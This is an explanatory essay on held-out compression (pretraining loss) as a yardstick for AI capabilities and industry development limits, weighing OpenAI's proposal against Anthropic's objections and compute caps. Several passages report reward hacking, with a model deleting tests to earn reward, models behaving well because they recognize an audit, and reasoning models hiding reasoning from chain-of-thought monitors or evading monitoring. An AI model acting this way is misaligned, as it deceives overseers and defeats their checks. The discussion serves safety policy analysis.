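# Is Held-Out Compression a Sound Yardstick for Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities?

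## How predicting text amounts to compressing it

Held-out compression measures how good a language model is without asking it questions, by testing how much it can compress text that the developer kept out of its training data. A language model assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a text. Those probabilities can be used to shrink a file, as a zip program does, and better predictions produce a smaller file. Researchers have long used this measure to check whether training is going well. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a yardstick that rival developers could share when they set safety standards. Whether it is suitable for that purpose depends on how closely compression tracks what a model can do, including dangerous things.

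### Short codes for likely words

Models split text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. Suppose a sender and a receiver hold identical copies of a model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits (binary digits) as possible. The sender can do this by using fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. The ideal length for a token with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, a token with probability 1/4 takes two, and each further halving adds one more. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average, provided that the probabilities are the true ones.

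Take a text of four tokens, to which the model gave these probabilities as it went along:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Width of the interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 3 | 1/64 |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 1 | 1/128 |

The bill comes to 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token.

The last column comes from arithmetic coding, the method that uses the model's probabilities to produce an actual compressed file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. The sender keeps the slice for the actual first token, gets new probabilities from the model for the next token, and divides that slice in the same way. After four tokens, the remaining slice is 1/128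 wide. The sender then transmits a number inside it in binary, which takes about seven digits because 1/128 is 2⁻⁷.

The receiver reverses this procedure. The model's first set of probabilities gives the first set of slices, and the slice containing the transmitted number identifies the first token. The receiver feeds this token to the model to get the next set of slices, and repeats these steps until it has recovered the original text exactly.

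According to Delétang and colleagues, arithmetic coding uses less than two bits more than the ideal total for a whole text, however long, plus a negligible amount from ordinary computer rounding. That excess is noticeable over four tokens but negligible over a million. Arithmetic coding also handles fractions of a bit, which matters a lot for language models. A token with a probability of 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but a scheme that gave each token its own codeword would need at least one whole bit for it.

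Conversely, a compressor can be treated as a language model. If adding the letter "e" to the end of a file makes the compressed version 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/8. So even gzip, the standard file-shrinking program, is a sort of language model, though a poor one. Developers train language models on text by minimizing these same added bits. As Delétang and colleagues point out, ordinary language-model training therefore already aims for maximum compression, even if no one ever writes a compressed file.

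The 7 bits do not include the size of the model, which both parties must already have. Adding that size gives the description length, a different quantity with its own difficulties.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers mostly use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes the unit from bits to nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the word's value in nats. The loss is the average of this value over all the tokens in a text. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the loss here.

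Two other measures follow from it by arithmetic:

- loss = bits per token × ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693
- perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss, or equally 2 raised to the power of the bits per token
- bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

The four-token text has a loss of 1.75 × 0.693, about 1.21, and a perplexity of about 3.36, meaning that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 3.36 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a fall of 0.1 in loss always cuts perplexity by a bit under 10%. OpenAI's proposal has "perplexity" in its title, but the company's chart plots the logarithm of perplexity, so the numbers on it are losses.

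Bits per byte allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. A byte is the basic unit of file size, roughly one character of English. If the four-token text is 20 bytes long, its rate is 7 ÷ 20, or 0.35 bits per byte. Suppose a second model splits the same 20 bytes into seven tokens and also uses 7 bits in total. It averages 1 bit per token, so its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Its per-token scores look far better than the first model's, but both compressed files are the same size, so both models score 0.35 bits per byte.

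The conversion rate between the two units depends on the text as well as on the model. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) found in *Know Your Limits* that their tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, averaged 3.92 bytes per token on general web text and 2.82 on mathematical web text. One of their small models reached a loss of 2.6 on the general text, which equals 0.96 bits per byte. The same loss on the mathematical text would be 1.33 bits per byte.

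Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. Badger and Neligeorge cite 2.58 bits per byte for gzip on Wikipedia text and 0.85 for a language model trained on fairly modest hardware. On a harder mixture of texts, two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, reached 0.55 and 0.54. The worked example's 0.35 is lower than any of these figures, so it is optimistic.

### Why the text must be new to the model

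If the test text was in a model's training data, the model may have memorized it. It can then assign nearly every token a probability close to 1, and the number of bits needed to encode the text drops towards zero. That score reflects memorization and gives little idea of how the model would do on anything else.

OpenAI tests its models on text that outsiders never had. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), a post for the AI evaluator METR, describes the company's published series as 13 models, all scored on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company excludes this code from training because public test questions, or close variants of them, appear in training data so often that benchmark gains increasingly reflect memorization.

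Academic groups without a private codebase test models on recent text instead. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) scored public models on web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data. Some overlap remains because new pages quote and copy old ones. Private code has the same problem to a lesser degree, because programmers borrow from public code.

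A held-out set also has to be large enough to give a stable average loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small one. The choice of text matters even when the model hasn't seen it before. Loss on company code measures how well a model predicts company code, and it has no fixed relation to loss on novels or chemistry papers.

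### A floor that nobody can locate

Even a perfect predictor would not get the cost down to zero, because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text settles. The average cost that remains when every probability is exactly right is the entropy of the text. It sets a floor under the loss:

loss = entropy + the extra cost of wrong probabilities

For example, encoding the tosses of a fair coin takes at least 1 bit per toss on average. A model that wrongly gives heads a probability of 3/4 uses 0.42 bits for each head and 2 bits for each tail, which averages to 1.21 bits per toss. Of that, 1 bit is the coin's entropy and 0.21 bits come from the model's error.

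Nobody can calculate the entropy of English as they can for a coin, because nobody knows the true probabilities. A model's score gives only an upper bound on the entropy. Shannon tried to estimate it by having people guess the next letter of a text, and took his results to mean that extra context stops helping after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used four open models in place of people. On web text, the number of bits needed per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, near the limit of what could be tested, with no sign of levelling off. Poetry needed more bits per character, and the number did seem to level off. The web result fits an old conjecture that the bits needed per character approach zero as the context grows, but it doesn't establish it. Estimates of this kind converge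 extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, so a trend over any finite range may mislead.

We also can't find the floor from a model's own confidence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a program that ignores context and always predicts each word at its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, because whatever it rates at 5% turns up 5% of the time. It is still a terrible predictor, far above the floor.

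The same researchers still had to assume a value for the floor. For their August 2026 web text they used 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33, and they call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. It affects how much a given drop in loss matters. The best model in one of the families they studied, with 9.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 0.446 nats per byte. It could still improve by 0.19 if the floor is at the low end of the range, but by only 0.12 if it is at the high end. A further improvement of 0.05 would close about a quarter of the gap in the first case and over two fifths in the second.

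### From base model to finished product

Developers build a chatbot or an agent in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it won't necessarily answer a question. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant or agent, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software (the "harness") lets the model apply it.

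Pretraining loss is the base model's loss on held-out text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A developer could also compute a loss for the finished assistant, but the figure would be hard to interpret because post-training rewards good answers, not accurate probabilities for the next word of an arbitrary document.

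Tests measure what the finished system can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research organization Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one score per model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then fits an S-shaped curve to the results of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, whose scores do not match the public ones because most of its benchmarks are internal.

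METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours.

### Three jobs for a yardstick

People who disagree about whether loss is a good measure often want to use it for different things, and some of those uses require more accuracy than others.

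Forecasting a capability is the least demanding use of the measure. A forecaster can attach a range to the prediction, widen it when the evidence is thin, and revise it when the next model arrives. A bias does little harm as long as it stays constant. Great precision would be wasted anyway, because capability itself is measured imprecisely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. It also dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Two respectable measures of general capability can therefore disagree about when progress sped up and by how much.

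An evaluation trigger is a measured value at which a developer must run specified safety tests. Many developers already publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes these frameworks as covering how and when developers will test for dangerous capabilities and how the results feed into decisions about development and release. A loss value could help developers decide when to test. A miss is worse than a false alarm, because it leaves a dangerous model untested, while a false alarm wastes some staff time and computing. A fairly crude measure is therefore good enough if the developer sets the trigger early enough that most of its mistakes are false alarms. It is not good enough if a class of models can become dangerous while their loss stays the same.

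A development cap is a measured value that a developer commits not to pass until it has met a stated safety condition. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Pachocki asks for such caps, along with shared norms for evaluating models by the time they are first used. A cap that is too loose lets a hazardous model through, while one that is too tight stops harmless and valuable work, which gives every company a motive to dispute or skew the measurement. The number must also mean the same thing at each company that signs up, which a private forecast does not require.

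According to the trend line Cotra and Denain fitted, OpenAI's published loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that pace, an error of 0.01 equals a little over three weeks of progress. That is too small to notice in a two-year forecast, but under a cap it could decide whether a company may go ahead with a model. Kaplan makes a similar distinction. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

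## The case for measuring AI progress by pretraining loss

Pachocki makes a stronger claim for loss than Kaplan does. He argues that AI systems gain new abilities mainly by becoming better compressors, so tracking loss means tracking what drives the whole field. The underlying idea predates OpenAI's chart by about twenty years.

### Compression as a test of intelligence

In 2006 Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, offered a cash prize to anyone who could shrink a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia further than before. His thesis is that compressing well requires intelligence. A program can save some space by learning that "u" usually follows "q", and more by learning spelling and grammar. After that, further savings require knowledge of the text's subject. In the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima", a program that has learned only grammar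 might treat the last word as one of 4,000 equally likely names, which takes about 12 bits to encode. A program that has learned the answer, and gives it a probability of 99%, needs less than a fiftieth of a bit.

Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, applied the idea to conversation in 2007. To compress a huge collection of dialogue extremely well, a program has to predict which replies are likely at any point. It could then generate likely replies and chat like a person, as a machine must do to pass Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence.

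Hutter also has a mathematical model of a perfect agent, which relies mainly on prediction. The model takes every computer program that could have produced the agent's observations so far and gives each a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits, so a program that is one bit shorter counts twice as much. The weighted programs predict what would follow each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run this model, but it splits intelligence into predicting what will happen and choosing what to do. A compression test measures only the prediction, so anyone who uses compression as a general measure of AI progress has to assume that prediction is the hard part.

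### From better compressors to new capabilities

Pachocki does think so. His post came two months after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that the call left open how anyone would measure the pace.

Pachocki thinks AI's intelligence comes mostly from one fairly simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. The many techniques developers use make AI look from a distance like ordinary software, with a separate technique behind each capability, but he thinks they mostly "harness" that intelligence. Reinforcement learning would be an example. It turns a base model into something that can finish a task, but on this view the base model already had most of the ability.

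Suppose, for example, that a proof has 50 steps and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently. It completes the whole proof about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is about 8%, and at 99% it is about 60%. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore turn a model that almost never proves the theorem into one that usually does. Later training can raise the success rate further by teaching the model to check its steps and try again, but this training is much more effective when the individual steps are already good.

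In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki says that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. He says a measure based on perplexity could therefore serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence, regardless of how much of the development process is automated.

That last point matters because AI systems now do some of the research that goes into their successors. Headcount and researchers' hours become poor measures of a company's pace if a few people can direct thousands of AI agents. Loss measures the result of the research, so a model's score on a given text doesn't depend on whether people or AI designed it. Pachocki warned that AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

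The argument depends on the claim that reinforcement learning mostly harnesses abilities a base model already has. If that is true, the base model's loss is a good guide to what developers will eventually get out of it. But if reinforcement learning creates new abilities, two base models with equal loss could lead to very different products.

### Thirteen models and one codebase

OpenAI had never published its perplexity scores before Pachocki's post. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) includes a digest of the post's main values. The perplexity and bits per token in the table below are calculated from the loss.

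| Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | Bits per token | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | A model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 | Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, also lists expert-level cybersecurity among the skills that came with falling loss, after fluent conversation and before the results on open mathematical problems. The expected window is around one bit per token, but that value is arbitrary and would shift if OpenAI tokenized its text differently.

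Loss fell unevenly. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3. It is far lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2, and lower still for an internal OpenAI model.

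Cotra and Denain put the average fall at about 0.022 a year until early 2026, about a seventh of the rate since. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in Pachocki's forecast would take around three years at the old rate, but only five or six months at the new one.

The theory has trouble explaining why OpenAI's products improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while loss was flat. Pachocki can answer that developers spent those years learning to use compressors they already had. That may be true, but if we attribute new capabilities to compression when loss is falling and to better use of existing models when it is flat, no chart could ever be evidence against the theory. The forecast for 0.68–0.70 is a better test because it could turn out to be wrong. It would be better still if it listed the capabilities to expect.

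Raschka is fascinated by how well the scores still correlate with how good the models seem in real use, though he notes that the scores don't measure success at tasks. The correlation is an impression that he doesn't support with a calculation, and it fits 2026 better than earlier years.

Firmer support comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, which ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov used only test texts from after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses for differences in tokenizers. A linear formula using only the base model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Loss doesn't explain all of that, because newer models scored higher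 than older ones with the same loss. Still, it is impressive that two numbers obtained without any test questions predict a score built from dozens of benchmarks.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to OpenAI's choice of code as the test text, because recent models train on more code and the test might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's experiment measured loss separately on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture, and the three losses correlated strongly. Individual datasets agreed less reliably, which is a reason to prefer a broad mixture to a single source such as one company's codebase.

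### The common limits

Davidmanheim quotes the whole paragraph in which Pachocki turns from measurement to policy. Pachocki makes two requests there. In one, he asks developers to prepare for models in the 0.68–0.70 window by agreeing on how to evaluate them and what to disclose about them. He also asks developers to "red-team" the safety cases, meaning to look for holes in the written arguments that a model is safe, by the time anyone first uses the models.

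The other request is for the common limits. Pachocki wants an industry standard with a first limit on development and a condition that developers must meet before they pass it. The limit would use a metric that people can track across companies. After meeting the condition, developers could continue to the next limit, which would have its own. As Kaplan understands the proposal, each company would adopt the limits individually.

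The condition concerns how well people can understand and monitor what AI systems do. Pachocki's one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the working that current reasoning models write out before they answer. He expects this kind of check to become less reliable as models improve. He also expects models to recognize more often that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative. Progress in AI therefore weakens the main ways of checking on models, and a limit would give people time to improve those checks.

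Much of this is still unspecified. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Pachocki expects new capabilities at 0.68–0.70, but he doesn't propose that range as the limit. He wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but doesn't name the others in the paragraph. He also doesn't explain there how anyone would decide that a successor to chain-of-thought monitors works well enough, or who would decide. That standard is the hardest part to specify because, although a company can measure a model's loss in an afternoon, there is no agreed scale for how well people understand the model.

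When critics objected that companies split text into tokens differently, OpenAI's Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied that adjusting for this is not hard and that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal. The post is therefore best read as an argument for writing a standard, with loss as the leading candidate for the number in it. In a message reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, points out that AI companies have already promised to develop safety standards under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, and suggests that a discussion of perplexity could help.

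### What Pachocki concedes

Pachocki doesn't propose to rely on loss alone, as the phrase "and other measurements" shows. overfeed.news reports a more specific concession, that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. A model that writes out its working can solve problems it would get wrong if it had to answer at once, but this improvement doesn't appear in its loss. For Pachocki this fits the theory, because written reasoning is another way to harness a compressor. Because loss misses this improvement, a company could also make its products much more capable at a fixed loss by getting them to reason better or for longer.

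He also concedes that he doesn't know what the next capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted the earlier capabilities either. Developers could therefore take a low loss as a warning to expect new capabilities, but still not know which ones to test for.

### Why supporters prefer loss to the alternatives

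Benchmark scores and training compute are the two obvious alternatives to loss for setting a numerical limit on AI development. Supporters of using loss see problems with both.

Benchmarks become less useful as models approach a perfect score. If the best model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly, a far better model can gain at most three points, and perhaps none if the last three questions are faulty. Loss also has a limit, the entropy of the text, but nobody has to keep writing harder questions. OpenAI's chart shows no sign yet of loss levelling off near a floor, as it has been falling faster in 2026 than ever before. Loss also gives partial credit. A model that assigns the right token a probability of 20% scores better than one that assigns it 10%, while on a typical benchmark both might get the question wrong.

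The GPT-4.5 team preferred loss partly because public test questions leak into training data. According to Weights & Biases, the team also held that a model that is better at compressing the next token is better at generalizing to things it hasn't seen before.

Benchmark writers must also decide in advance which abilities to test, so abilities that nobody thought of go untested. Predicting a large body of text tests many abilities without anyone having to list them. Suppose a file of code contains a function, followed by a check that the function returns 7 for a certain input. A model that has worked out what the function does might give "7" a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11 nats, while one that can predict only that a digit comes next would give it 10%, for a loss of 2.30 nats. A big codebase contains a great many tokens like this "7", but they are mixed in with far more easy ones,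 such as closing brackets, so even a big improvement on the hard tokens may move the average only slightly.

Computing power is a poor measure of AI progress because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Suppose a rule allows 10²⁶ operations per training run, and better methods halve the operations needed for a given loss each year. After three years, a developer could obey the rule and still train a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ operations when the rule began. A limit on loss would have stopped that model. In a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, argues that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of computing. Tenobrus therefore considers perplexity a much better direction than computing power alone, though it may not be exactly the right metric.

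OpenAI's chart can't show how large that effect has been, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would help separate how much of the 2026 drop came from better methods and how much came from bigger training runs.

The public endorsements offer more praise than detail. Altman, who as head of OpenAI might be expected to praise its work, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra's support is more informative because she works for an outside evaluator. In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase also quotes, she calls perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around under many possible schemes for pacing AI, and hopes that other companies will publish theirs.

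Mowshowitz agrees that the field needs better measures and considers loss a good candidate for one of them, with two reservations. Loss covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture", and scores from different model families are hard to compare. He doesn't think the second problem should delay publication, because the change in loss from one model to the next within a family matters most at first, and each company can show that without matching its scores to anyone else's. He called on Anthropic and Google to release their figures, and asked Anthropic to give its reasons if it thought the metric was poor. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time, along with his objections to using it as a limit.

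## The case against relying on pretraining loss

Kaplan and Pachocki largely agree about the danger. Kaplan wants developers to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people no longer control the result. He would keep measuring loss to help avoid this, but he objects to basing a limit on it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices for years, thinks any limit on how capable a model may be is a poor way to slow AI down, however well developers measure capability.

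### Three problems with a limit on loss

A developer knows a base model's loss before reinforcement learning begins. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Pachocki sees this as an advantage because reinforcement learning may bring risks of its own and knowing the loss beforehand gives some warning. But loss measured this early misses whatever the later training adds. In Kaplan's clearest example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, one of the company's reasoning models, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model on that index.

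Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A developer can conclude from a very low loss that the model will be capable, which is reason enough to run safety tests, but a high loss doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

Kaplan also expects that a limit on how low loss may go would make loss a less reliable measure. This follows Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Companies would want their loss to look high, and they could raise it through choices about training and text formatting without weakening the finished product. According to 机器之心's account of the argument, this would cost a company almost nothing, since no customer pays for a low loss. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, the company would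 have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could catch the lie more easily.

That is a good argument about models that companies sell, but it is weaker for models used only internally, because no customer sees them. A company could report the score of a hastily post-trained version and finish the post-training later. Kaplan's preferred measure therefore also needs outside checking, which he asks for.

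Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss could change how companies build models. If they can't improve the base model, they can give a smaller, cheaper one much more reinforcement learning. They could also include ordinary next-token prediction in the reinforcement learning stage, where a rule about pretraining wouldn't apply. He thinks the resulting models might be more dangerous than the ones the cap prevented.

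### Whether heavier reinforcement learning is riskier

Reinforcement learning trains a model in environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Suppose an environment awards a point whenever a program passes its tests, and the model can edit the tests. Deleting a test then earns the same point as fixing the program, and more training in that environment strengthens the habit of deleting tests. Anthropic has thousands of environments, and according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

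Pretraining has a simpler objective. In Kaplan's experience over several generations of Claude, stronger base models learn more general lessons from alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models behave as people intend. He cites four models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, their scores ranged from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, down to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the largest.

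机器之心 notes that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the audit. The two models in between scored 3.10 and 2.79, so the trend doesn't depend on Fable 5.2 alone, but four models are very few. The comparison suggests that a bigger base model behaves better after similar post-training. To assess a cap, Kaplan needs to answer a slightly different question, which is what happens when a company keeps the base model fixed and increases the reinforcement learning. His evidence on that comes from the faulty environments and general experience.

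OpenAI worries that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan concedes much of this. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked.

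Kaplan answers that monitors are models too and will improve with the same pretraining. This helps when the text contains evidence of bad behaviour that a weak monitor would overlook. It doesn't help much if the model never wrote its reasoning down, though a monitor could still catch the action that followed. On balance, Kaplan thinks it is riskier to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Nobody has published an experiment that compares the two dangers directly, and which one is greater may be the most important disagreement between the companies. A cap on loss limits the more dangerous part of training if OpenAI is right, but encourages more reinforcement learning, the greater danger, if Anthropic is right.

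### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement. The first is the model's capability after post-training, which he suggests measuring with an index such as the ECI. The second is the model's ability to evade monitoring, which developers would test directly. The third is how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people are still involved in it.

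These measurements are closer than loss to the things people fear. A model that can evade its monitors is a problem whatever its loss, and rapid research without people is very nearly what Kaplan wants to avoid. But the measurements are also messier. A company can get a capability score only after it has built the finished model, and tests of evasion will be less convincing if test awareness rises as Pachocki expects.

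AI's contribution to research may be the hardest to measure. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get help from AI will also buy more computing power to test their extra ideas, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. It would be difficult to base a limit on either estimate when two careful estimates for the same company differ this much.

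Kaplan would make the numbers trustworthy by putting independent evaluators inside the companies, with access much like an employee's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. The evaluators could test models that the public can't use, which matters because a company's best internal model can be well ahead of anything on sale. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored almost seven points higher on the company's index than its strongest released model.

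The measurements would also fit a proposal by Amodei. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for research into more capable AI, which would leave time for safety tests. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. Kaplan's alternative to a cap on loss would therefore combine measurements with a pause. Like Pachocki's proposal, it is incomplete, because he hasn't said what score on any of the measurements should stop a company from going ahead.

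### Limiting research instead of models

Stein-Perlman made his case in a comment under Davidmanheim's post on the day Pachocki's proposal appeared. He shares two of Kaplan's objections, that companies could easily raise their loss and that a limit on loss wouldn't affect post-training. His main objection is that if a company may not build models above a certain capability, its researchers can still look for better ways to train models, and that progress accumulates. This objection applies equally to a limit on the ECI.

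Suppose a limit holds for two years, and each year researchers find methods that triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. They can test these methods on small models that are well within the limit. When the limit lifts, the company can train a model that would have taken nine times as much computing when the limit began. Capability stays flat for two years and then jumps, which is a bad way to encounter unfamiliar risks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised this problem too, so Kaplan seems to accept at least part of the argument.

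Theft could cause the same jump. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole the accumulated methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower US progress would leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms and models to steal. But this benefit depends on slowing the research itself.

Stein-Perlman also sees no good way to decide when developers have met Pachocki's condition for lifting a limit. He thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers would have to choose between waiting indefinitely and resuming on weak evidence.

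His favourite alternative is a compute cap, which limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. Current laws set thresholds for individual training runs instead, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and that Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding it. But he adds that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it, which is an argument for limiting the total a company uses.

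Stein-Perlman links to a detailed version by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its computers, sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research. They propose a cap of around 15%, with the rest going mainly to customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by about a year. They think a year is probably too little, and would use it to prepare stronger rules.

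### How much a compute cap would slow research

The answer depends on what research needs. Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% leaves about 23% of the original amount. If labour stayed the same, progress would continue at about 52% of its old speed (0.23^0.45). But AI agents do some of the labour, and they run on the same capped computers. If labour fell in the same proportion, progress would fall to about 23% of its old speed. Under these assumptions, the cap would slow software progress by a factor of between two and four.

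How much a compute cap would slow AI progress depends largely on whether researchers can replace experiments with thought. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes they can't, and goes further by treating experimental compute as the only input to new algorithms. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, and it rules out by assumption a runaway process driven by software alone. If AI researchers become so good that they need few experiments, a compute cap would lose much of its effect when it mattered most.

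Stein-Perlman's worry about sudden jumps also applies to compute caps. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A company that has moved its chips to serving customers could quickly move them back. But it would have discovered fewer new methods in the meantime, so it would have more catching up to do than a company coming out of a limit on capability alone.

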